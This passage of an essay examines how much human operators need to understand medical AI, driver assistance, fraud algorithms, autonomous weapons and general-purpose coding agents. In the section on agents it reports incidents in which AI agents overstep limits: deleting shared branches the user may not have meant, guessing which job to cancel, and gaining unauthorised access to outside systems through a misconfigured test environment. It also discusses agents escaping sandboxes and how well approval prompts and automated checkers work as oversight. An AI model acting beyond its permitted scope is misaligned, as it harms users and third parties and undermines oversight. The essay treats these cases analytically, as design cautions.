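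Still, doctors shouldn't have to work out the consequences of the training data for themselves. A warning that the program "often misses a collapsed lung when there is no drain" is easier to use than the accurate description "trained mainly on treated patients." A better warning would also tell doctors to examine those X-rays without relying on the program. Cabrera's descriptions of AI errors apparently lacked this kind of instruction.

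### Can reliability replace explanation?

Some people think good test results can justify using a system nobody can explain. They often compare such a system to a drug that works in trials even though its mechanism is unclear. Others reply that decisions need reasons, or that test results don't show how the system will behave in situations nobody has tested.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the "track-record" argument for relying on a proven system. If the system is reliably more accurate than you are, you should adopt its answer instead of weighing it against your own opinion, because mixing in a less reliable judgement is likely to make the result worse.

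The chest X-rays can be used to test this argument. Suppose a doctor finds 85% of collapsed lungs with or without a drain, and that the doctor and the program make their mistakes independently. Among X-rays that do show a collapsed lung, how often is the doctor right when the two disagree? If p is the share that the program finds, the answer is

(1 − p) × 0.85 ÷ [(1 − p) × 0.85 + p × 0.15].

The doctor is right in only 10% of disagreements when the patient has a drain (p = 0.98), but in 79% when the patient doesn't (p = 0.6). The track-record argument therefore holds for treated patients but fails for untreated ones, even though the program's overall record is better than the doctor's. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which a real hospital would also have to consider.

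The missing drain is a defeater, meaning information that shows an output to be wrong or the system to be unreliable in this case. Lange's own view makes room for defeaters. Users should defer to a proven system by default but hold back in any of these situations:

- the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- an equally reliable person or system disagrees;
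- the user has a reason that the system probably did not consider.

To apply the last condition, a doctor has to know what information the program receives. If it receives only the X-ray, it can't account for the patient having been stabbed an hour ago. People may not realise this by themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that participants who could not see inside the price model wrongly assumed that it accounted for the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. A list of inputs is a low-level detail, but it is short and easy to use.

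Some evidence suggests that replacing the doctor's judgement would waste information. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI systems together were more accurate than either alone because they made different kinds of errors. But the study measured the combined answers of groups. In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and the result was often worse than the AI's answer alone. A doctor with useful information may still give it too much weight.

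The demand for reasons is strongest when someone has to answer for a decision. Suppose the hospital sends a patient home because the program found nothing, but the patient has a collapsed lung. Saying that the program finds 90% of collapsed lungs would be a poor defence if the hospital knew or should have known how badly it did on patients without a drain. The hospital owes the patient an explanation of why it trusted the program in this case and whether a doctor examined the X-ray. A list of the network's weights would not provide that. If the hospital had thoroughly tested the program on untreated patients and found it better than its doctors, the test results would be a large part of a good answer, even if nobody could explain how the program worked.

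A better argument for deeper knowledge is that it helps in unforeseen situations. A doctor who knows only that the program does badly when there is no drain knows about one tested failure, but a doctor who knows that it looks for tubes can also suspect that it might mistake a feeding tube for a drain and raise a false alarm, even if nobody has tested this. Similarly, people who knew how Kieras's control panel was connected could deal with malfunctions they had never practised.

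Such reasoning can also go wrong. The program may rely on tubes in a more complicated way than the doctor thinks, and some people who understood the control panel gave up on it too early. A doctor who predicts a new failure from how the program works has reason to be careful and ask for a test, but the prediction doesn't show that the program is wrong about the current patient.

### A rule for low-level facts

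The evidence supports requiring operators to know a fact about a system's inner workings or training data when it predicts a failure they can recognise and act on. This rule applies the questions about action, time and design to facts that don't directly describe the system's behaviour.

Operators need to know a fact about a system's inner workings or training data if it predicts a failure they can recognise and act on. The 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor meets this rule because it predicted a failure that pilots could have recognised by its pattern and stopped with a switch, if they acted early enough. The scarcity of untreated patients in the X-ray program's training data also meets it, because a doctor can see whether there is a drain and can examine the image independently. The number of training images does not meet the rule, and the network's weights meet it only if someone has worked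 out which failures they cause.

Someone has to do that work, because the rule applies only to failures that people have found or have reason to expect, and finding them may take the detailed knowledge that the operator can do without. The developers of the X-ray program should therefore know what its training images contained and check whether it relies on tubes. If they don't, there may be nobody who can warn the doctor.

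## Changing the design so that the operator needs to know less

The developers of the X-ray program could warn doctors that it often misses a collapsed lung when the patient has no chest drain. Or they could make the program give no answer on those X-rays and pass them to a doctor. Doctors would then need to know less about the program, but the hospital would need enough doctors to read the X-rays it passes on. Measures like this always have a drawback, and they often require the operator to know something new.

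### Keeping the system within its limits

If a car's automation is meant only for motorways, the driver has to know this, remember it and notice when the motorway ends. With a geofence, the car checks its position against a map of approved roads and turns the automation off everywhere else. The driver loses the automation on some roads it could have handled, and somebody has to keep the map up to date.

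A geofence can enforce only limits that depend on place. To enforce a limit on fog or worn lane markings, the car has to recognise those conditions, sometimes with the sensors they impair. Drivers who find that the car will drive itself only on the motorway may also wrongly conclude that it can handle anything that happens there.

A speed limit can make it unnecessary to know how far the sensors reach. Suppose a car detects a stationary object 60 metres ahead by day but only 30 metres ahead at night, takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, it needs

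0.5 × v + v² ÷ 14 metres

to stop. That comes to 60 metres at about 92 km/h and 30 metres at about 62 km/h. If the designer caps the automation at 60 km/h after dark, the car can stop for whatever it detects, and the driver doesn't have to know the range. The price is a slow journey, and the cap doesn't help with objects that the car fails to detect at all.

Designers can also change the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could run in a separate lane. Its passengers would then not need to know about this weakness, but a city would have to build the lane.

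### Stopping and declining to answer

A fallback such as pulling over makes the exact time budget less important to the driver, but its safety depends on where the vehicle stops. Stopping on a hard shoulder is fairly safe, but stopping in the fast lane is dangerous, and an aircraft can't stop in midair. The fallback also starts only if the system detects a problem, so it doesn't protect against errors the system makes with high confidence.

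Abstaining has the same weakness. Suppose a program judges 1,000 scans and gets 60 wrong. Its developers make it abstain on the 200 scans it is least confident about, which include 45 of the 60 errors. It still gets 15 of the other 800 wrong, so its error rate on the scans it answers falls from 6% to 1.9%.

Whether patients benefit depends on how accurately the doctor reads the other 200 scans. If the doctor gets 15% of them wrong, there are 15 + 30 = 45 errors in total, compared with 60 without abstaining. If the doctor gets 25% wrong, there are 65. Abstaining reduces the total only if the doctor's error rate on these scans is below 45 ÷ 200, or 22.5%.

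The doctor no longer has to know which scans the program is likely to get wrong, but has to be good at reading hard ones. The 15 remaining errors may be harder to catch, because doctors who know that the program refers doubtful scans to them have less reason to question the rest.

### Monitoring the driver or teaching the driver

The Tempe operator knew that the car could fail and watched television anyway. Driver monitoring systems address this problem by tracking where drivers are looking, or whether their hands are on the wheel, and sounding an alert if they seem inattentive. Stricter versions slow the car or lock the driver out of the automation if the driver keeps ignoring the alerts. Even these can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

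Two experiments from the University of Toronto help show what drivers should learn about a car that steers and controls its speed but needs constant supervision. Both compared a training video that explained a range of situations in which the car's assistance systems fail with one that stressed that the driver remains responsible. The second video used two scenarios to show what happens when a driver does and doesn't pay attention.

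*Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) compared the videos in an online study without any monitoring. ("ADAS" stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) Before the training, just after it and several weeks later, about 60 people watched dashcam clips and said whether they would take over from the car. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) reports the results in more detail. Among people new to such systems, both videos improved their ability to tell when to take over, and neither was significantly better than the other.

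The video on limitations had drawbacks. Just after watching it, people were more inclined to say that the systems would fail and that they themselves would take over, but this difference between the groups had disappeared by the later session. Two newcomers said they wouldn't use the systems at all because there were too many limitations. In the weeks between the sessions, only three people in the whole study encountered a limitation that their training had covered.

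The second experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), put 47 people in a driving simulator with attention monitoring. One group had seen the video on responsibility, one had learned about the limitations, and one had received no training. When there was no sign of a hazard on the road, the responsibility group took fewer glances of three seconds or longer at another task than either of the other groups. The group that had learned about the limitations took over more slowly than the untrained group.

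The two experiments don't show that monitoring makes knowledge of limitations unnecessary, because neither compared drivers with and without monitoring. The online study also recorded only what people said they would do, and the simulator groups were small. The results do suggest that a long list of limitations is a poor way to prepare drivers, with or without monitoring, since a driver who accepts that they must always watch the road is ready for many failures they have never heard of.

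Not all the evidence favours one kind of training. A study by Safe-D, a transport safety research programme, found no differences in knowledge, trust or performance between types of training. In another study, reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, 90 people drove the same car. Half were told that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about what it could do. They came away more confident, sometimes too confident, than those who were told it was called "DriveAssist" and were taught about its limitations and the driver's responsibility.

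The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) reports that formal instruction improves understanding, but that most drivers neither seek nor receive it and learn mainly by trial and error. A design that is safe only for trained drivers is therefore unsafe for most of its users.

### Showing the operator that an output may be wrong

An operator also does not need to know about a system's errors in advance if a warning appears when an error is likely. Such a warning is a defeater. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the output is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that the system is unreliable in this case, whether or not the output is true.

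The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes, which killed all 290 people on board, illustrates both kinds of defeater. The ship's equipment first identified the plane correctly as civilian. But because an operator had forgotten to reset its range, the equipment then picked up an aircraft standing at an Iranian base and returned a military identification. A warning about the range would have been an undercutting defeater. The airline schedule was a rebutting defeater, and so was the plane's climb, because an attacking plane would have been descending.

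The crew had the schedule but missed the flight in it, partly because the area's four time zones confused them. The screens showing that the plane was climbing were far from the one that tracked its path. Designers therefore have to place defeaters next to the output they concern and make sure the operator sees them in time.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using an algorithm that marked some benefit applications as potentially fraudulent. An official then decided whether to investigate. Management deliberately gave the officials as little information as possible. The officials learned whether an application was suspicious but not why, and they had no other way to check.

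The algorithm wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. Officials could look at all the data once they had opened an investigation, but this took a long time. They often viewed flagged applicants so critically that they penalized them for small mistakes. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that using dual nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The scandal was an important reason for the cabinet's resignation in 2021.

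A course on how the algorithm worked might not have helped the officials much. For example, someone who knows that a program's answers come from a coin toss understands it completely, but still can't tell which answers are wrong. The officials needed information about the applicant, or about how the algorithm performed on people like the applicant.

Some philosophers of technology recommend that designers work through the ways an output can go wrong, as engineers already do for mechanical parts, and look for defeaters for each. For the Dutch system, the list might look like this:

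| Why the flag may be wrong | What the official could see | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is inaccurate on some cases | A warning that its confidence is low, or that it relied on an odd feature | Undercutting |
| Fraudsters have changed their methods | A note that a feature behind the flag no longer indicates fraud | Undercutting |
| The algorithm lacks relevant information | Documents from the applicant, such as a letter from the childcare provider | Rebutting |
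| The algorithm is biased | A test showing that the flag disappears if the nationality changes | Undercutting |
| The pattern it relies on is a coincidence | Often nothing, so designers have to check the science before they build the system | None |

Some invented figures show how the two kinds differ. Suppose that 2% of applications are fraudulent, and that the algorithm flags 80% of these and 8% of the honest ones. The odds that a flagged application is fraudulent are

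(2 ÷ 98) × (80 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.20,

which is a probability of about 17%.

Now suppose the applicant has dual nationality, and the official learns that the algorithm flags 40% of honest applicants who do. If such applicants are no more or less likely to commit fraud than others, and the algorithm catches the same share of fraud among them, the odds become

(2 ÷ 98) × (80 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.04,

a probability of about 4%. This is an undercutting defeater. Dual nationality says nothing about whether the applicant is honest, but it makes the flag much weaker evidence.

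Or the official might learn that the applicant has lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years. If that is true of 60% of honest applicants and 6% of fraudulent ones, the original odds of fraud fall tenfold to 0.02, a probability of about 2%. This is a rebutting defeater, because it would count in the applicant's favour even if there had been no flag. But the calculation assumes the algorithm had not already used the tax records. If it had, the official would count the same evidence twice and might let fraudsters through.

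Officials with defeaters don't need to memorise where the algorithm goes wrong, but they do need to know what each warning means, what to do about it, and that the absence of a warning doesn't prove the flag is right. If warnings appear too often, officials will lose time or start to ignore them, so someone has to decide how strong a defeater must be before it appears. That threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be.

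Evidence that operators use defeaters well is limited. The warning about an unusual apartment led people to correct the price model more, but on-screen advice about the traffic-light detector made no significant difference.

### The designer's duty to the operator

All these measures let designers decide what operators don't need to know, and designers could abuse this. The managers of the Dutch system, for example, could have simply declared that the officials needed to know almost nothing, because the algorithm did the judging.

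Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain van den Hoven's answer to this with the example of an airliner's collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally follow the system and have no time to examine it. They therefore have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and is then trapped by the system can be responsible for the collision. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their own duty, that person may be responsible.

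Because the pilot has a duty to check, the designer has a duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult. By this standard, the Dutch system was badly designed even for the cases it got right, because the officials couldn't find out whether it was treating applicants fairly. Operators also need time to use the information they have. Recruiters who get a program's score for a job interview can often watch the recording, but many are too busy. Operator contestability, the ability of the person in charge to challenge an output, requires information, time and the authority to overrule the system.

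Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, doubts that knowledge is a good enough basis for assigning responsibility, because designers can't foresee everything that will matter. Kuilman would put more weight on what designers ought to do, and would have them let people challenge a system throughout its life and change it in response. Such challenges would also help with van den Hoven's standard, because "unduly difficult" is vague, and a designer who alone decides what it means can interpret it so that no check counts as too difficult. Complaints from operators and the people a system affects are one way to find out whether a check is too difficult in practice.

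### Spreading the understanding over several people

If the operator doesn't need to know a fact, somebody else usually does. Designers can know a system's errors in detail, a regulator can turn that knowledge into conditions of use, and the operator can follow a short rule. If someone else knows why a weapon must stay five kilometres from any building site, the soldier using it might need to know only the rule.

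The danger is that programmers know a weapon's limits but the commanders who take responsibility for it do not. This may happen even when both groups do what their job descriptions say. The commanders therefore need to learn the limits. Programmers could, for example, be responsible for explaining them to commanders in terms of places and targets, and commanders could practise with the weapon until they have seen it fail.

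Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute a more optimistic view to Roorda. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's existing targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that it will be clear who is to blame if a commander uses one anywhere else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control a weapon without being close to it in time or space, but they think Roorda assumes too readily that current procedures will be enough for future weapons.

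### Setting limits before launch

Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can remain under meaningful human control even if nobody can watch or stop it after launch, provided that the people who deploy it have set suitable limits on where and when it operates and what it attacks.

Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working but enemy tanks may still be out. The commander can also set it to switch off after an hour, or require several sensors to agree before it attacks.

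Limits on where and when the weapon operates reduce the number of bulldozers it encounters, but don't make it better at recognising them. The commander therefore needs to know little about how the weapon classifies objects, but a good deal about the area. If farmers are harvesting through the night because rain is forecast, the limits can fail even though the weapon does what the commander expected.

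Wood argues, against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that a system can be under control without responding to moral reasons. On this view, a thermostat is under its owner's control even if it lets the room get too cold for a visitor with a medical condition. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it negligently. People can make terrible decisions with systems they control, so showing that a weapon is under control in Wood's sense doesn't show that anyone should use it. But Wood does require the people who deploy a system to understand it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to choose limits that work. Wood also rules out weapons that continue to learn in the field.

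Wood is more worried about some systems that leave every decision to a person. Programs that recommend targets can lead people to approve the machine's choices without really making their own. The Dutch officials were in a similar position. A commander who carefully limits a weapon and then loses contact with it may have more control than an official who approves every flag.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that the less users understand a system, the more restricted their use of it should be. People should not deploy a system unless they have at least a minimal grasp of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how severe those mistakes would be. Those who understand only a little more than this may deploy it within narrow limits of place and time, but only if they cannot use a more predictable system,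 delegate the task to other people or learn more first.

Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a resource that runs out. They describe a commander who can cope with the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might then let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles while keeping other decisions for herself.

The rule is sensible, but the people who most need tight limits are the least able to choose them. A commander who has never heard about the bulldozers might restrict the weapon to one hour and a few square kilometres, and still send it over a building site. An exhausted commander would also struggle to work out limits during an attack. Wood and Rebera say that superiors should withhold opaque systems from people who lack the judgment to use them. It would make sense to withhold them from people who lack the knowledge too, and to have someone who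 understands the system set the outer limits in advance.

### Losing the skill to step in

Operators who leave most of the work to a machine get out of practice, but they may still have to step in when it fails, which is often when the work is hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". A design that reduces what operators need to know during normal operation may therefore leave them less able to cope when the machine fails.

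Some designs erode the operator's skill more than others. A geofence hardly affects a driver's skill, because the driver still drives everywhere outside it. A car that drives itself nearly everywhere and hands over only in emergencies gives the driver almost no practice. The program that abstains on 200 scans is somewhere in between. Doctors still get practice on hard scans, but they may lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

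One remedy is deliberate practice. The hospital could have doctors read a random 40 of the other 800 scans without the program's answers. On average, these would include fewer than one of the 15 remaining errors (40 × 15 ÷ 800 = 0.75), so the practice would do more to maintain the doctors' skill than to catch mistakes. Practice also has to resemble the emergency. An hour of ordinary driving every week doesn't teach drivers to look up from a film and avoid a lorry, so they would need a simulator or a training track, and few would use one unless they had to.

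The other remedy is a fallback that works without the operator. It is better when emergencies are too rare to keep people in practice, or too fast for them to respond. But the designer then has to show that the fallback is safe enough by itself, without counting on an unpractised operator as a backup.

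## Setting the level for general-purpose AI agents

A car's object detector has one job, so its developers can at least try to list what it misses. A general-purpose AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out whatever task it receives, for example by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. Its operator might have it fix a fault in an online shop and then compare insurance policies. Nobody can list everything such an agent can and cannot do, because the tasks people will give it are not all known in advance.

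### What one right answer seems to show

People still have to decide which tasks to give an agent, and they usually do so by trying a few and generalising from the results. To study how people generalise, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on 79 kinds of question, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

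For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. A statistical model could partly predict the changes they did make. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, people were unlikely to think better of an AI model's chemistry after it got a basic question about colour right, but more likely to think worse of it after it got that question wrong.

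Language models fail differently from people, so a correct answer to one question is weaker evidence that they will get another right. Llama-2, a model from 2023, answered an economics question about household spending correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but not in another that was almost identical. In both cases, seeing the right answer made people more confident about the question the model got wrong.

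As a result, a more capable model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can only do arithmetic, and a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the weaker model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. They assume that the stronger model can do all mathematics, give it all 300 questions, and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 unit and a wrong one costs c, the stronger model is worth

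200 − 100c,

which is less than 100 whenever c is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in eight real models, which they scored from 0 to 1 on how well people's confidence matched the models' answers. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally. When mistakes counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lowest, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The people in this comparison were also simulated with the statistical model.

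These models are old, and someone who uses an agent every day sees hundreds of results, not one. There seems to be no comparable survey of people who use current agents. The closest recent evidence is an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which errors on simple diagrams lowered people's bids for an AI tool about as much as errors on complex ones. So it is unclear whether users still treat failure on an easy task as especially informative.

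### One success rate for many kinds of work

Current agents still succeed far more often at some kinds of work than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users. The 46% covers a different period and set of tasks, so it is not the average of these two rates.

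Suppose a researcher has several tasks that would each take three hours by hand, and that giving one to an agent and checking the result takes an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has lost that hour and still has three hours of work to do. Delegating saves time only if

1 + (1 − p) × 3 < 3, or p > 1 in 3,

where p is the agent's chance of success. A researcher who knows only the 46% figure will delegate everything. One who knows the rate for each kind of work will delegate the monitoring and write the serving code by hand.

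The difference also affects how many failures go unnoticed. If the researcher's check misses one in ten, about 2 in 100 monitoring tasks will contain an unnoticed failure, compared with 7 or 8 in 100 pieces of serving code.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise in the success rate since March. Such a rate depends partly on how well operators choose tasks, so an operator who chooses badly should expect a lower one.

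A task's apparent difficulty may not help operators choose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of OpenAI models' cyberattack skills. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. An operator who had concluded from the older model's results that the "easy" label didn't predict a higher success rate would have been wrong about the newer model.

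### How quickly the knowledge expires

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had compromised a better defended network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted any way into the network. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

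*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI, which specialises in such tests, had expected this one to hold "for a lot longer". Progress is also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

An ordinary operator can't keep up with changes in an agent's abilities by studying. It is more useful to know which version they are running, whether anyone has tested that version on similar work, and whether their precautions depend on the agent being unable to do something. For example, an administrator might let an agent run on a well-defended network because the current model has never managed to break into one. A single update could make that reason invalid, even if it also made the agent better at every task it was given.

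### Approving actions one at a time

If nobody knows in advance what an agent will do, a person could approve each action before it happens. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August.

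A high approval rate proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

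Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users approve 97% of the harmless ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The chance that an approved request is dangerous is then

0.001 × 0.864 ÷ (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.00089,

or about 1 in 1,120. The approval has hardly reduced the risk. If users refused 89% of dangerous requests, the chance would be about 1 in 8,800.

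Anthropic's figures show people giving up approvals over time, though it doesn't compare new users with experienced ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

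Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents. This may be because a plan concerns what they want, which they know better than anyone. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure isn't evidence that they would spot a dangerous one.

Anthropic's log of incidents helps show what an approver has to know. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent found branches on a shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user might have meant only those on their own computer. To judge a request to run that command, an approver would have to know:

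- what the command will do, including anything else it sets off;
- whose work it affects;
- whether anyone can restore what it deletes;
- whether it goes beyond what they asked for;
- what the agent will do if they refuse.

People may overlook the last item. Someone who thinks refusing will end the task has a reason to approve, but they lose little by refusing if the agent will then look for a safer way.

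Even a careful approver may lack a fact that the agent has. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete it. If a request shows only the command and the job's name, the approver can't tell that the agent guessed. If the agent disclosed the guess in the request, the approver would have a reason to check.

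Since August, an automated checker has reviewed actions in place of the user by default on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had stopped. However, Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker, though the sessions may have differed in other ways.

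The user can partly make up for a weakness in the checker. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. It would make sense for the checker to look for dangerous commands and for the user to confirm only that they wanted this done to these files, since they are best placed to judge that.

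If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Users need to know that these requests appear only after repeated blocks, and so deserve more attention than the hundreds they used to approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### One coding task in three designs

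A developer at an online shop might ask an agent to write a program that deletes customer accounts unused for five years. The developer could approve each step, review only the finished program, or let the agent act freely inside a restricted workspace. For example, OpenAI runs the cloud version of its coding agent Codex in an isolated container, in effect a separate computer, with network access off by default.

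The four questions for deciding whether an operator needs a fact give different answers for the three designs:

| Fact | Approval of each step | Review of the finished program | Free action in a restricted workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent can reach the real customer database | Needed before approving any command that uses a database | Needed before the work starts: at the review, it is too late | Needed when setting up the workspace |
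| What each command does | Needed | Drops out: the commands have already run | Drops out: a bad command can damage only the workspace |
| Whether the program picks the right accounts | Needed before it runs on real accounts | Needed: this is what the review is for | Needed before the program leaves the workspace |
| How often the agent gets such programs wrong | Needed for deciding how closely to check the program | Needed for the same reason | Needed for the same reason |
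| The agent's success rate over all tasks | Drops out: too general to guide any decision here | Drops out | Drops out |

An operator who approves each step needs the most knowledge and has the least time to use it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each used an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time a day, and that most had at least four agents running at once at the daily peak. If those agents asked for approval every five minutes, each researcher would get about 550 requests a day. Reviewing them for half a minute each would take about four and a half hours.

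Reviewing the finished program lets the developer concentrate on whether it does what the shop wants. They might notice that it counts customers who log in without buying anything as inactive. But a review can't undo what the agent did while writing it. If the agent tested the program on the real database, it may have deleted those customers' accounts before the developer reads the code.

In a workspace with made-up customers and no network, the agent can try the program as often as necessary, and the developer doesn't have to understand the commands. However, the program is useful only once it runs on real accounts, so the developer still has to understand the program as well as they would in an ordinary review. Anthropic notes that somebody has to configure each new capability in an isolated workspace, and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation.

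The developer also has to know what the workspace is connected to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Whoever sets up a workspace should test its connections instead of relying on a description of them, and check which passwords and shared folders the agent can use.

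### Can anyone meet the tracing condition?

The tracing condition requires somebody to understand a system well enough to answer for its effects, and arguably nobody understands a general-purpose agent that well. Its developers can't list its capabilities, specialist testers are surprised by them, and users generalise from a few successes. If so, the agent is outside meaningful human control no matter how many of its actions somebody approves.

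That seems right for an agent with broad access to a company's systems, but it is too strong for one in a restricted workspace, because a person can know what effects an agent may have without knowing everything it can do. An agent that has no route to the shop's customer database can't delete anything from it, even if no one foresaw that it would try. The person who set up the workspace can know this and answer for it, much as Wood's commander can answer for a weapon by limiting where and when it operates.

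The developer needs to know less about an agent that can reach only the workspace. As an invented example, suppose losing the real database would cost the shop $2 million and rebuilding the workspace would cost $2,000. The developer thinks the chance that the agent destroys whatever it can reach is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If it can reach the real database, the expected loss is between $200 and $20,000, so the developer needs a much better estimate before deciding whether to use the agent. If it can reach only the workspace, the expected loss is between 20 cents and $20, and a better estimate would hardly matter.

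But a 1 in 100,000 chance that the agent gets out of the workspace and destroys the real database would add another $20. So once the agent is in a workspace, the developer may gain more from learning how secure the workspace is than from learning about the agent's other abilities.

How secure the workspace is depends partly on what the agent can do, so unknown capabilities are still a problem. The problem is narrower, though, because somebody only has to find out whether this version of the agent could get out of this kind of workspace. An ordinary developer can't test that, so the agent's maker or a body like AISI would have to test each new version.

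An agent can also do the wrong thing within its limits. It can stay inside the workspace and still write a program that deletes the wrong accounts, so someone who understands the shop has to check the program. And some tasks can't be done in isolation. An agent that answers customers' emails, for example, has to be able to send replies.

Operators should therefore control general-purpose agents mainly by limiting what the agents can affect, and have someone who knows the work judge anything that goes beyond those limits. A company should give an agent more access only if someone there can foresee what the agent might do with it and is prepared to answer for the result. The shop's agent, for example, should not have the database password unless someone at the shop meets both conditions.

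## What laws and standards require operators to understand

An online shop can largely decide how well someone must understand its coding agent. If the shop also used AI to choose whom to hire, European Union law would eventually set some of the requirements for understanding that system. Hospitals, aviation and armed forces have their own rules. For each rule, it helps to ask what the operator must know and who must make that possible.

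### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants and safety components of many medical devices. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. The Act calls both "operators", and describes the individual in charge as a person "to whom human oversight is assigned".

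The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on oversight. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it, including for unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
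- intervene, or stop it safely.

The Act requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds the measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out.

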